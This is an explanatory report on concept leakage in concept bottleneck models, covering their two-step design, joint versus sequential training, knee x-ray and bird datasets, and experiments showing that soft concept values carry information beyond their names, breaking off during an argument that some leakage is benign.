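# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models: can a learned predicate be trusted to mean what it is named?

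## What a concept bottleneck model is and why its named concepts were trusted

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. It first turns its input into a value for each of several properties that people named in advance, then computes the answer from those values only. The standard example takes x-rays of knees, estimates values for "bone spur" and other signs that radiologists look for, and uses these values to grade the severity of arthritis. Most neural networks for such tasks are end-to-end models, which go straight from pixels to grade with no named values in between.

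Researchers call the named properties concepts. For each concept, the model learns a predicate, a function whose output stands for a statement such as "this knee has a bone spur". A radiologist might compare that output with her own reading of the image and correct it, and an engineer might write a rule that a car must stop whenever the predicate for "pedestrian present" is true. Both assume that the output means what the concept's name means. Training partly supports this assumption, because it fits the output to examples that people have labelled. But with a finite set of examples, the output can agree with the labels and still stand for something other than the concept, or for the concept plus something more.

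The current design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which revived an older idea. In 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals used a layer of named attributes, but end-to-end networks later overtook them in accuracy. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) still treats most newer concept-based models as variations on the 2020 design.

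### The two functions

Let x be the input (the pixels of an x-ray), c the true values of the k concepts, and y the true answer. The concept encoder g maps the input to k predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those values to the predicted answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

Usually, g is much larger than f. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a deep image network as g and a small three-layer network as f. For a second task, identifying birds, f was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of concept values, which a person can read off.

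Turning an ordinary network into a bottleneck model takes little work. The developer resizes one layer to have k units, one per concept, and adds a term to the training objective that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. The training examples need concept labels as well as answers. After training, the model needs only the raw input.

Two similar designs lack the essential property that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. In one, the network predicts the concepts as an extra output beside the answer, so editing a concept value does not change the answer. In the other, the label predictor receives both the concepts and the raw input, which creates a side channel around the named concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that this side channel spoils any attempt to edit one concept in isolation, since the same concept may also reach the predictor through the raw input.

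### Three ways to train it

Training needs two loss functions, which measure how far a prediction is from the truth. L_Y is the loss on the answer, and L_C is the loss on the concepts, summed over all k of them.

Independent training fits the two halves separately. The encoder g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and the label predictor f minimises L_Y(f(c), y). f trains only on true concept values, but in use it receives predicted ones, which contain mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as the trade-off for the strongest tie between concepts and their human meaning.

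Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its outputs by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets the label predictor adjust to the errors that g tends to make.

Joint training fits both halves at once, by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The weight λ sets how much matching the concept labels matters relative to getting the answer right. At λ = 0, training ignores the concept labels and produces an end-to-end model; as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best answers while keeping concept accuracy high on validation data (labelled examples held out of training to tune the model). This was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, but the two values cannot be compared directly because the tasks have different losses and numbers of concepts.

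The choice of training scheme affects the meaning of a concept mainly because the encoder receives a signal from the final answer under joint training, but not under independent or sequential training. If a slightly different value for "bone spur" leads to a better arthritis grade, joint training will push the encoder towards that value, and only the λ term counteracts this. Koh and colleagues described joint training as a way to let the model's version of the concepts change so that its predictions improve, and they counted this as an advantage.

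### Soft values, hard values and corrections by hand

For a concept with a yes-or-no label, the encoder computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, and a standard function converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. With soft concepts, the label predictor receives the probability or the logit, while with hard concepts it receives only a yes or no, after rounding. Suppose the encoder gives one knee a 0.97 probability of a bone spur and another 0.62. A person reading the rounded output sees "bone spur: yes" for both, but a label predictor with soft inputs receives two different numbers and can treat them differently.

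Usage of "hard" and "soft" varies. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls a whole model hard if it combines rounded values with independent training, and soft if it combines probabilities with joint training. In the plainer sense, the words describe only the values. The bird models that Koh and colleagues built in 2020 were soft in that sense under sequential and joint training, because f learned from the encoder's raw scores in both.

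An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the true one, and the model recomputes its answer. For example, a radiologist who recognises that an apparent bone spur in a knee image is only an artefact can correct that value to update the model's arthritis grade. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not change the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis. A concept therefore has to be a reliable sign of the answer, but need not cause it.

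### Information, and when a list of concepts is complete

Much of the later dispute concerns how much information a concept value gives the label predictor. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. An accurate report of the result removes all of it, while a report that is wrong one time in ten removes only about 0.53 bits. A yes-or-no label for "bone spur" can carry at most one bit, but a soft value can carry more because it can take many decimal values. Researchers call it leakage when a learned concept value carries information beyond what the true concept label carries.

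How much a model can gain from leakage depends on whether its concept set is complete. A set is complete if knowing all its values exactly leaves nothing else in the input useful for predicting the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0: once the concepts C are known, the input X offers almost no further information about the answer Y. His example of an incomplete set is a list without "scales" for a model that has to recognise reptiles. Verghese and colleagues use a slightly different test and call a set incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the answer remains once the concepts are known. The two tests agree when the input determines the answer, but if the answer depends partly on chance or on the labeller's judgement, a set can be complete by the first test and incomplete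 by the second, because some uncertainty remains even when the whole input is known.

### The knee x-rays and the birds

Koh and colleagues worked with two datasets, and the birds in particular recur throughout the later literature.

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the radiologists' standard measure of severity, here on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists graded all 10 concepts. Four are for bone spurs at different places on the thigh bone and shin bone, so "bone spur" is shorthand for four graded values. Another four are for hardening of the bone at the same places, and two are for narrowing of the joint space.

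Even the true labels need careful interpretation. In the study, radiologists graded most of these signs only in patients who reached a certain severity in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following an earlier analysis, entered zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody recorded a grade. Koh and colleagues also dropped 8 of the 18 recorded signs, including cysts, because these were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training data. This procedure does not guarantee that the remaining ten form a complete set.

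The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote over noisy annotations to give every bird of a species the same attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that this makes the attribute set complete by construction, since each species has its own profile.

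### The case for trust

The names were trusted for a structural reason and an empirical one. The structural reason is that f computes the grade from the ten values that g outputs and has no access to the image, so two x-rays with the same ten values must receive the same grade, whatever else differs between them. Someone who knows the ten values and f therefore knows everything that went into the grade, and can work out what the grade would have been if the joint space had not been narrow.

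Explanations of an ordinary network after training do not have this property. A common method is the probe, a small classifier fitted to the internal activations of a finished network. A probe may show that bone spurs are predictable from those activations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a result shows the information is present, not that the network uses it. The question does not arise in a bottleneck model, because f receives only the displayed values.

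People trusted the named concepts partly because Koh and colleagues found that the predicted values matched the labels on patients and photographs not used in training, and that the model's answer usually improved when an expert corrected a wrong value. In medicine, radiologists also use the same signs to assign the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, so the concepts are part of what the grade means and the model reaches its answer in a similar way to a radiologist.

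This view is still current. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models built to be readable, the wording is that a strict bottleneck "guarantees that the reasoning process is grounded in the defined concepts", at some cost in accuracy. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, put the trust down to the labels: because human annotation supervises every concept, people can place significant trust in the predictions. (The same survey has leakage as the first entry in its list of limitations.)

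Newer models of this design use far more concepts than the ten signs on a knee. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built the language model Steerling-8B around a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts, plus an unnamed channel for whatever those concepts miss. They report that larger models of this kind predict their concepts more accurately and route more of each prediction through the named part, but these are the company's measurements of its own models. Because of the unnamed channel, the strict 2020 guarantee that the answer depends only on the named concepts does not hold for Steerling-8B.

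The structural part of the argument holds by construction, but it is only about the ten numbers. It would still hold if someone swapped two of their names or removed the names altogether. Only the empirical part can show that the names are correct, and in 2020 that part consisted mainly of the accuracy figures.

### What the accuracy figures were

Koh and colleagues compared the three training schemes with a standard end-to-end model. For the x-rays, the table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors extra weight. For the birds, it gives the share of wrong predictions. The standard model does not produce concept values, so its entries in the last two columns come from probes.

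| Model | Arthritis grade (error) | Bird species (wrong) | Knee concepts (error) | Bird concepts (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, sequential and joint models were slightly better than the standard one, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as a standard model trained on all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by six or seven percentage points, though joint training recovered most of that loss. These figures come from image networks of 2016 design and don't show how a present-day model would score, but they still matter because the case for trust began with them.

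Trust in the concept names depends on the errors in the concept columns. Koh and colleagues rescaled the knee concepts so that a model that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. The error of 0.53 is much better and corresponds to an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and true values, but it leaves more than a quarter of the variation in the radiologists' grades unexplained. For the birds, an error of 3.4 per cent over 112 attributes means an average of nearly four wrong attributes per photograph. The models' 97 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only about one attribute in ten is present in a typical case. A predictor that always answered "absent" would be right about nine times out of ten, though the bottleneck models clearly beat that.

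Surprisingly, the jointly trained model has the lowest concept error of the three on the birds, even though joint training is the only scheme in which training on the final answer can change the concepts. Either that change did no harm or concept accuracy is the wrong measure for detecting the harm, and we can't tell which from the table.

### What a name may promise

Koh and colleagues wrote that a model with perfect concept accuracy "across all possible inputs" makes predictions that align with the true concepts, while a model with low concept accuracy may not. They added in a footnote that a model may score well on concepts in a skewed validation set by relying on spurious correlations, which hold in that data but fail elsewhere. No test set covers all possible inputs, so a high score on ordinary cases is evidence of alignment only on similar cases.

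The condition also combines several things that a reader may expect of a value named "bone spur". The reader may expect the value to match the label a radiologist would give. They may also expect it to carry no other information, so that the label predictor gets information about bone spurs through it but not about the patient's age or the final grade. Finally, they may expect it to track actual bone spurs in cases the training data did not cover, such as another hospital, another x-ray machine or a patient unlike those in the study. This report separates these expectations because the papers often treat them together, though the division is not established in the field.

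Espinosa Zarlenga lists three measures the field uses to evaluate these models: how accurate the answers are, how accurate the concepts are, and whether the answers improve as an expert supplies more true concept values. Only concept accuracy bears directly on whether a concept means what it is named, and it measures agreement with the concept's labels. The answers can be accurate whatever the concepts mean. Improvement under correction depends on how f uses the concept values as much as on what g has encoded in them.

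A concept value can match its labels and still not mean what its name says. If the two knees with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.62 both have bone spurs, rounding gives the right label each time and concept accuracy is perfect. But the gap between the two numbers might follow the severity of the disease, in which case the value carries more information than whether spurs are present. Beginning with *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), researchers have found this kind of extra information in many trained models. Rounding the value to yes or no removes the information in that gap but does not ensure that the value tracks bone spurs. If spurs were correlated with one make of x-ray machine in the hospitals that supplied the training data, a predicate that responded to the machine would match the labels there and fail at hospitals without that correlation.

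Koh and colleagues made one test of this last kind. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species always appeared against its own type of background during training, and then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model got 63 per cent of the species wrong and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent, which is evidence in favour of using concepts. But the bottleneck models also got about 7 per cent of the attributes wrong, twice the rate on the ordinary photographs, although changing the background does not change a bird's attributes. Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. They wrote that it would depend on which concepts were chosen and on what changed between training and test.

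## The case against trust: how concepts come to carry extra information

Critics of concept bottleneck models argue that training encodes other information about the input in the extra digits of a soft concept value. They argue that the label predictor uses this information, while a person reading the values has only the concept names to interpret them by.

### How a "yes" can hold a severity grade

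Consider an invented dataset. Half of its knees have no bone spurs and a severity grade of 0. The other half have bone spurs and divide evenly between grades 1, 2 and 3. The encoder gives these scores for "bone spur":

| Severity grade | Share of knees | Radiologist's label | Encoder's score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | no | 0.05 | no |
| 1 | 1/6 | yes | 0.62 | yes |
| 2 | 1/6 | yes | 0.80 | yes |
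| 3 | 1/6 | yes | 0.97 | yes |

Every rounded score matches its concept label, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. A label predictor that received only the true concept label would have to guess among three grades whenever that label was "yes". Given the score, it can identify the grade exactly. The grade has 1.79 bits of uncertainty. The true concept label removes 1 bit and the score removes all 1.79, so the leakage is 0.79 bits of mutual information.

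In this table the extra information is about the answer, which makes it concepts-task leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the learned value of concept i shares more information with the answer Y than the true label does. Interconcept leakage is the same excess with another concept in place of the answer, I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). It would occur if the "bone spur" score followed joint space narrowing more closely than true bone spurs do. The two signs occur together in patients, so some overlap is legitimate and only the excess counts as leakage.

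The scores would also mislead a radiologist. A score of 0.62 looks like doubt about whether there is a spur, but every knee with that score has one. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that leakage rules out reading a concept value as the probability that the concept is present.

### Why joint training rewards the coding

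Joint training minimises the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the concepts. For categorical predictions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct category. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Suppose a clean encoder gave every knee with a bone spur a score of 1. The label predictor could do no better than give grades 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one third each. The label loss would be ln 3, or about 1.10, on half the knees, which averages 0.55 over the whole dataset. The encoder in the table avoids this loss but adds a concept loss for each score that falls short of 1, which averages 0.12. The coded scores therefore give a lower total loss whenever 0.12λ is less than 0.55, which means λ below about 4.5.

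Raising λ weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the encoder can move the code closer to 1. Scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 for the three grades add only about 0.002 to the average concept loss, so the coding still lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 300. All three scores look like certainty to a person, but the corresponding raw scores are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, which even a simple label predictor can separate. Real networks can't place their outputs with unlimited precision, so a large λ does limit leakage in practice.

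In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to a missing term in the training objective. The objective requires each unit to hold enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for holding more. In the worst case, they point out, a unit could encode the entire x-ray and still meet this requirement. This argument is about what training permits, and experiments are needed to find out how much extra information trained models encode.

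### One concept at a time

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model on the knee x-rays for each of the ten signs, with that sign as its only concept. They compared each model with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for the same sign. They used the same λ of 1 as Koh and colleagues and averaged the results of five training runs, which varied very little. The table gives the error on the arthritis grade.

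| Model | One concept (lowest and highest of ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concept | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A model that used a concept only for its meaning could not beat the best possible predictor that has the true concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above that predictor's. The joint models did better than the predictor with the true concept for all ten signs. The clearest case is the tenth sign, whose true value was tied for the least useful of the ten, with an error of 0.80. The joint model that had only this sign reached 0.44, the lowest error of the ten joint models and about the same as that of Koh and colleagues' end-to-end network. A single number named after a weak sign therefore gave the label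 predictor about as much information on the grade as an ordinary network could get from the whole image.

The test is deliberately extreme, because one sign is a very incomplete concept set and gives the model the most to gain from leakage. With all ten signs, the predictor given the true values reached 0.16, far better than the joint model's 0.42, and the joint model can no longer beat that ceiling in practice. The comparison therefore can't show how much the full model leaks, or that it is free of leakage.

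Margeloiu and colleagues found a different sign of leakage in bird models that had the full list of 112 attributes. They used an attribution method to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the label predictors' outputs. They compared each model's pattern of contributions with that of a predictor given the true attributes, using R², which is 1 when one pattern fully accounts for the other. The joint model scored 0.24 and the sequential model 0.47. The researchers concluded that the models used the predicted concepts as proxies for information about the answer. Attribution methods are disputed, so this evidence is weaker than the error figures.

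They considered the sequential and independent models roughly equal to the predictor with the true concept, and suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. Their results cast some doubt on this equality for the sequential model, which had a lower error than the true-concept predictor for nine of the ten signs, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other. Those gaps are much smaller than the joint model's, but larger than the variation between runs.

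### Why leakage survives when the encoder never sees the answer

In sequential training, the encoder learns only from concept labels, so its training doesn't reward encoding the task label. Anita Mahinpei, Justin Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that its soft concept values still carry information beyond the concepts.

A classifier for "bone spur" in effect draws a boundary through the space of possible images, with the spurs on one side. Its score is close to one half for images near the boundary and close to 0 or 1 for images far from it. Images that differ in ways other than whether they show spurs often lie at different distances, and so get different scores. For instance, a knee with large, obvious spurs may lie further from the boundary than a knee with one faint spur. If large spurs go with severe arthritis, the score will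 follow severity even though no one trained it to.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, demonstrated concept leakage with a simple example. They placed four clusters of points on a plane, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and used "is in the upper half" as the concept. The clusters at −2 and 1 have the answer 0, and those at −1 and 2 have the answer 1. Each half of the plane contains both answers equally, so the concept label doesn't help predict the answer. But the concept score rises with height, so each cluster has its own range of scores, and the label predictor can learn which range goes with which answer. It was right 86 per cent of the time with soft scores and 50 per cent of the time, the same as chance, with rounded ones.

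Mahinpei and colleagues ran a test on images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images. The true value of both concepts was now "no" for every image, so a predictor given the true concepts could only guess, and would be right half the time. The sequential model was right 69 per cent of the time. Its encoder was trained only on the label "no", but the label predictor used small differences in the encoder's outputs from one image to another.

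To find where the information came from, they also computed the direction along which the images vary most (the first principal component). Position along this direction was enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with that position, and the score for "is a 5" had one of −0.67. The two scores were, roughly, noisy copies of a general feature of the images.

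Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and a different kind of label predictor. They got 67 per cent with soft scores and 51 per cent with rounded ones. When they put the missing digits back, the gap shrank to 64 against 60 per cent. The effect therefore persists, but its size in the original experiment depended heavily on the two concepts' digits being missing.

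In a further test, Mahinpei and colleagues used synthetic data with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. Here the concepts were somewhat relevant:

- A predictor that received the true concepts got 74.5 per cent of the answers right.
- A predictor that received the encoder's scores got 95.9 per cent right.
- A network that worked directly from the input features got 99.3 per cent right.

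The encoder identified the correct concept only 87 per cent of the time, yet its concepts were far more useful than the true ones. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores and found that the encoder had barely changed the layout of the data and had mostly passed on the two input features under three concept names. When they squeezed the scores into the range between 0 and 1, the layout became more distorted and accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent. Someone comparing the two models might think one had concepts better suited to the task, though the concepts were identical and only the output function had changed.

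### Concepts with no meaning at all

If scores carry information about the layout of the data, they should do so even when the concepts mean nothing. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on images of 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s, again with the task of telling odd from even. For each concept, they drew a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values and labelled each image "true" or "false" by which side it fell on. They trained an encoder to predict these arbitrary concept labels, then trained a label predictor on the encoder's scores.

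The soft scores gave higher accuracy than the true yes-or-no labels for every number of random concepts tested. Accuracy rose with the number of concepts for both, and with soft scores it approached the 99 per cent that a similar network achieved directly from the pixels.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart. Suppose a network represents each image by d numbers, and flat boundaries can separate the classes in that representation. Then, with high probability, a bottleneck of random concepts keeps the classes separable once the number of concepts is on the order of d. High accuracy from a concept list that long is therefore weak evidence that the names on it contribute anything, since a list of random directions could do as well.

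### Spare units and decorrelated units

A natural remedy is to give the extra information a separate place in the model. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random quantities, x, y and z. The concepts were whether each quantity was positive, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were. The model was trained jointly on the concepts and the answer, with seven transformed versions of the quantities as inputs.

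Mahinpei and colleagues first withheld the concept for z. The concepts for x and y determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the answer depends entirely on z. The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on the true concepts for x and y reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest those concepts allow. The joint model with units for x and y reached 0.999.

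The two named units had encoded the missing information about z. Each predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, although z is independent of both x and y. The units also predicted their own concepts slightly less well, with AUCs falling from more than 0.999 when all three concepts were included to 0.97 and 0.98 when z was withheld. The extra information had therefore caused the unit for x to rank some examples incorrectly.

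Mahinpei and colleagues next added a third, unnamed unit, which could have taken up z and left the other two clean. The named units still predicted z, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The paper also reports that the unnamed unit failed to align consistently with z, because its AUC for z was 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 between runs. That figure may understate what the unit learned. Nothing fixes the direction of an unnamed unit, so an AUC near 0 means that it encodes z in reverse, and such a wide spread would also arise if it captured z in some runs and inverted it in others. Two other results also suggest that the unit learned something about z. When it was added, the named units' AUCs for their own concepts returned to above 0.999, and their AUCs for z fell close to those of the model that had all three concepts (0.64 and 0.66). The unnamed unit therefore seems to have reduced the leakage without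 removing it, though even the model with all three concepts leaked a little under joint training.

Concept whitening, a method from 2020, forces the units to be uncorrelated with one another and rotates them so that each lines up with examples of one concept. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned two units with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so they examined a run that passed all of the method's own purity checks.

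In that run, a small network that received the output of any single unit could identify any of the three concepts with more than 95 per cent accuracy. One reason the checks missed this is that they use a single summary number per unit, while each unit in this model outputs a grid of numbers, which can hold much more information. The other is that two quantities can be uncorrelated and still share a lot of information, since correlation measures only linear relationships. The final layer gave a weight of 0.874 to the "is a 1" unit and 0.056 to the "is a 2" unit, although the two concepts matter equally to the answer. A reader of those weights would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the task works. The result about grids applies to models with large concept representations, not to models that keep one number per concept.

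### Whether separate models hide information in the same way

If each jointly trained model encoded the extra information in its own way, one model's label predictor couldn't decode another model's concept values. A researcher tested this on the bird photographs and posted the results informally, as work in progress. The researcher kept each photograph's own attribute labels instead of giving every bird of a species the same ones, which makes the task much harder. Joint models identified the species correctly about 70 per cent of the time, and sequential models about 40 per cent. The researcher attributed the difference to extra information in the joint models' concept values.

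The researcher trained two joint models separately, then swapped their parts so that half the time each label predictor received concept values from the other model's encoder. The swap was expected to disrupt both models and perhaps force them to give up their private codes, but accuracy hardly changed. Measurements from the first phase of training showed that each label predictor could already predict labels well from the other encoder's values, before the models had interacted.

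Both models started from the same image network, pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, and only the smaller parts on top of it began from random values. When the researcher randomly switched off half the units in a layer of one model during training, swapping worked less well but still gave much better accuracy than a sequential model. Swapping also became less effective the further apart the two models' concept-loss weights were. When the image networks started from random values, the models no longer shared a code, but they were also much less accurate, which makes the comparison uncertain.

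So the code seems to come mostly from the common starting network, whose features give both models the same convenient information to pass on. The code still differs between models, since a small classifier could tell which of two encoders had produced a set of concept values between 82 and 98 per cent of the time. The joint models' values also differed most from the sequential model's for attributes whose labels hardly vary from bird to bird and so carry little information of their own, though the strength of this pattern varied between models.

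This is one person's experiment on one dataset, and it needs repeating with other starting networks. If the result holds, agreement between two separately trained models on a concept value would not show that the value means what it is named, because both models could leak in the same way.

### What the critics conclude

The same problem arises in newer models. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a joint model to sort news articles with pictures into categories, using concepts proposed by a language model. It reached 98.1 per cent accuracy, almost matching the 98.5 per cent of the same network without a bottleneck. But when they measured leakage, they found more concepts-task leakage in the concepts that the model predicted poorly. Concepts with more of this leakage also tended to share more unintended information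 with each other.

Leakage is hard to notice because it usually makes the answers better. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A person reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that the model relied on youth and would have no reason to suspect that basketball was involved.

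Mahinpei and colleagues give a similar warning about medicine. Suppose a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data, and its value for "increased tremors" predicts the diagnosis very well. A doctor might infer that tremors and the disease are strongly correlated in these patients. But the value could predict the diagnosis well because it carries other information about movement, and tremors themselves might be only weakly correlated with the disease.

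The critics conclude that a user who sees a high value for a concept can't tell whether it is high because the concept is present or because the encoder is using that unit to pass on other information. This problem applies most directly to soft values and incomplete concept sets. Verghese and colleagues note that leakage is more likely when the concepts don't fully describe the task, and that concept sets tend to be incomplete in practice.

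## The case for allowing some extra information

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real tasks require some leakage and that designers should control where it goes. He disagrees with critics who treat leakage as a defect to remove, because a model without it can be no more accurate than its list of concepts permits, and real lists leave things out.

### What an incomplete list costs

His example of recognising reptiles without the concept "scales" shows how forbidding leakage can reduce accuracy. Suppose a dataset has equal shares of lizards, snakes, frogs and earthworms, and a model whose only concept is "has legs" must name the animal. The animal's identity has 2 bits of uncertainty, and the true concept removes 1. A model held strictly to that concept can separate lizards and frogs from snakes and earthworms, but it has to guess within each pair, so it will be right at most half the time,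 however good its encoder is. The photograph also shows whether the animal has scales, which is the missing bit, so I(Y; X | C) = 1. In a model with only that one concept, this bit can reach the label predictor only as leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. Some newer methods get their concepts and labels from large general-purpose models instead of human annotators. The resulting bottleneck models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, even in their developers' own evaluations, which suggests that their lists miss something too. These methods also need concepts that people can put into words and general-purpose models that cover the field, and many specialised tasks have neither.

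The argument also depends on a value judgement by Espinosa Zarlenga, who assumes that a large loss of accuracy is highly undesirable even in exchange for a more readable model. He cites user studies in support. If he is right, a designer whose list of concepts is incomplete must either let the model use information beyond the named concepts or give up on concept-based models for the task.

### Unnamed units and concept embeddings

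The simplest way to let information bypass the concepts is to add unnamed units to the bottleneck, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with their third unit. In the resulting hybrid model, the label predictor receives both the named and unnamed values, but the concept loss applies only to the named ones, and an intervention changes only those.

A concept embedding model instead gives each concept more room. In the version that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept i. The vector cᵢ⁺ stands for the concept being present and cᵢ⁻ for its being absent. In the later experiments on birds, each vector has 16 numbers. A scoring function takes a weighted sum of all 32 numbers and converts it to a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two vectors in proportion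 to that probability:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) cᵢ⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts, while a person sees the probabilities.

To intervene, the user sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0. If the model gave "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and the bird does have white wings, the correction replaces a mixture that is nine-tenths cᵢ⁻ with cᵢ⁺ alone. The network computed cᵢ⁺ from this photograph, so any other information the vector holds about the bird survives the correction. A plain soft model has only one number for each concept, so a correction also erases any information leaked through that number. During training, the developers also set each p̂ᵢ to its true value with a probability of 0.25, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

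These models matched or beat networks trained without concepts. On a task that sorted celebrity photographs into 256 classes using only 6 concepts, the concept embedding model was 5 percentage points more accurate than the network without concepts.

Researchers disagree about what the vectors hold. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all the input information in such a model flows through concepts, because the labels supervise the whole vector. Parisini and colleagues reply that the labels supervise only the probability, so the vectors can carry any amount of other information as long as the probability is right. The form of the concept loss supports Parisini and colleagues, since it constrains one weighted sum of 32 numbers and leaves the rest free. The 2022 experiments also support them. Among birds with white wings, the vectors for "white wings" formed smaller clusters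 by species. In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes and used its vectors to predict the other 84. They got 94.3 per cent right, against 91.8 per cent for a hybrid model. They took this as a sign of meaningful representations, but it also shows that vectors named after some attributes carry information about others. Correlations among the attributes account for part of that.

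In 2022 the same researchers objected to hybrid models because they found that corrections had little effect on a hybrid's accuracy, and they argued that its unnamed units undermined users' trust. Four years later, Espinosa Zarlenga uses a hybrid as his main example of acceptable leakage, and he now attributes the problem to training.

### When leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition splits the learned value of each concept into two parts. C̄ᵢ is the part that an intervention changes, and Rᵢ is the residual, which the intervention leaves alone. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the named unit, and all the concepts share the unnamed units as their residual. R stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

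- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual holds nearly everything about the answer that the input contains and the true concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). When everything else in the bottleneck is known, the part that an intervention changes still adds about as much information on the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

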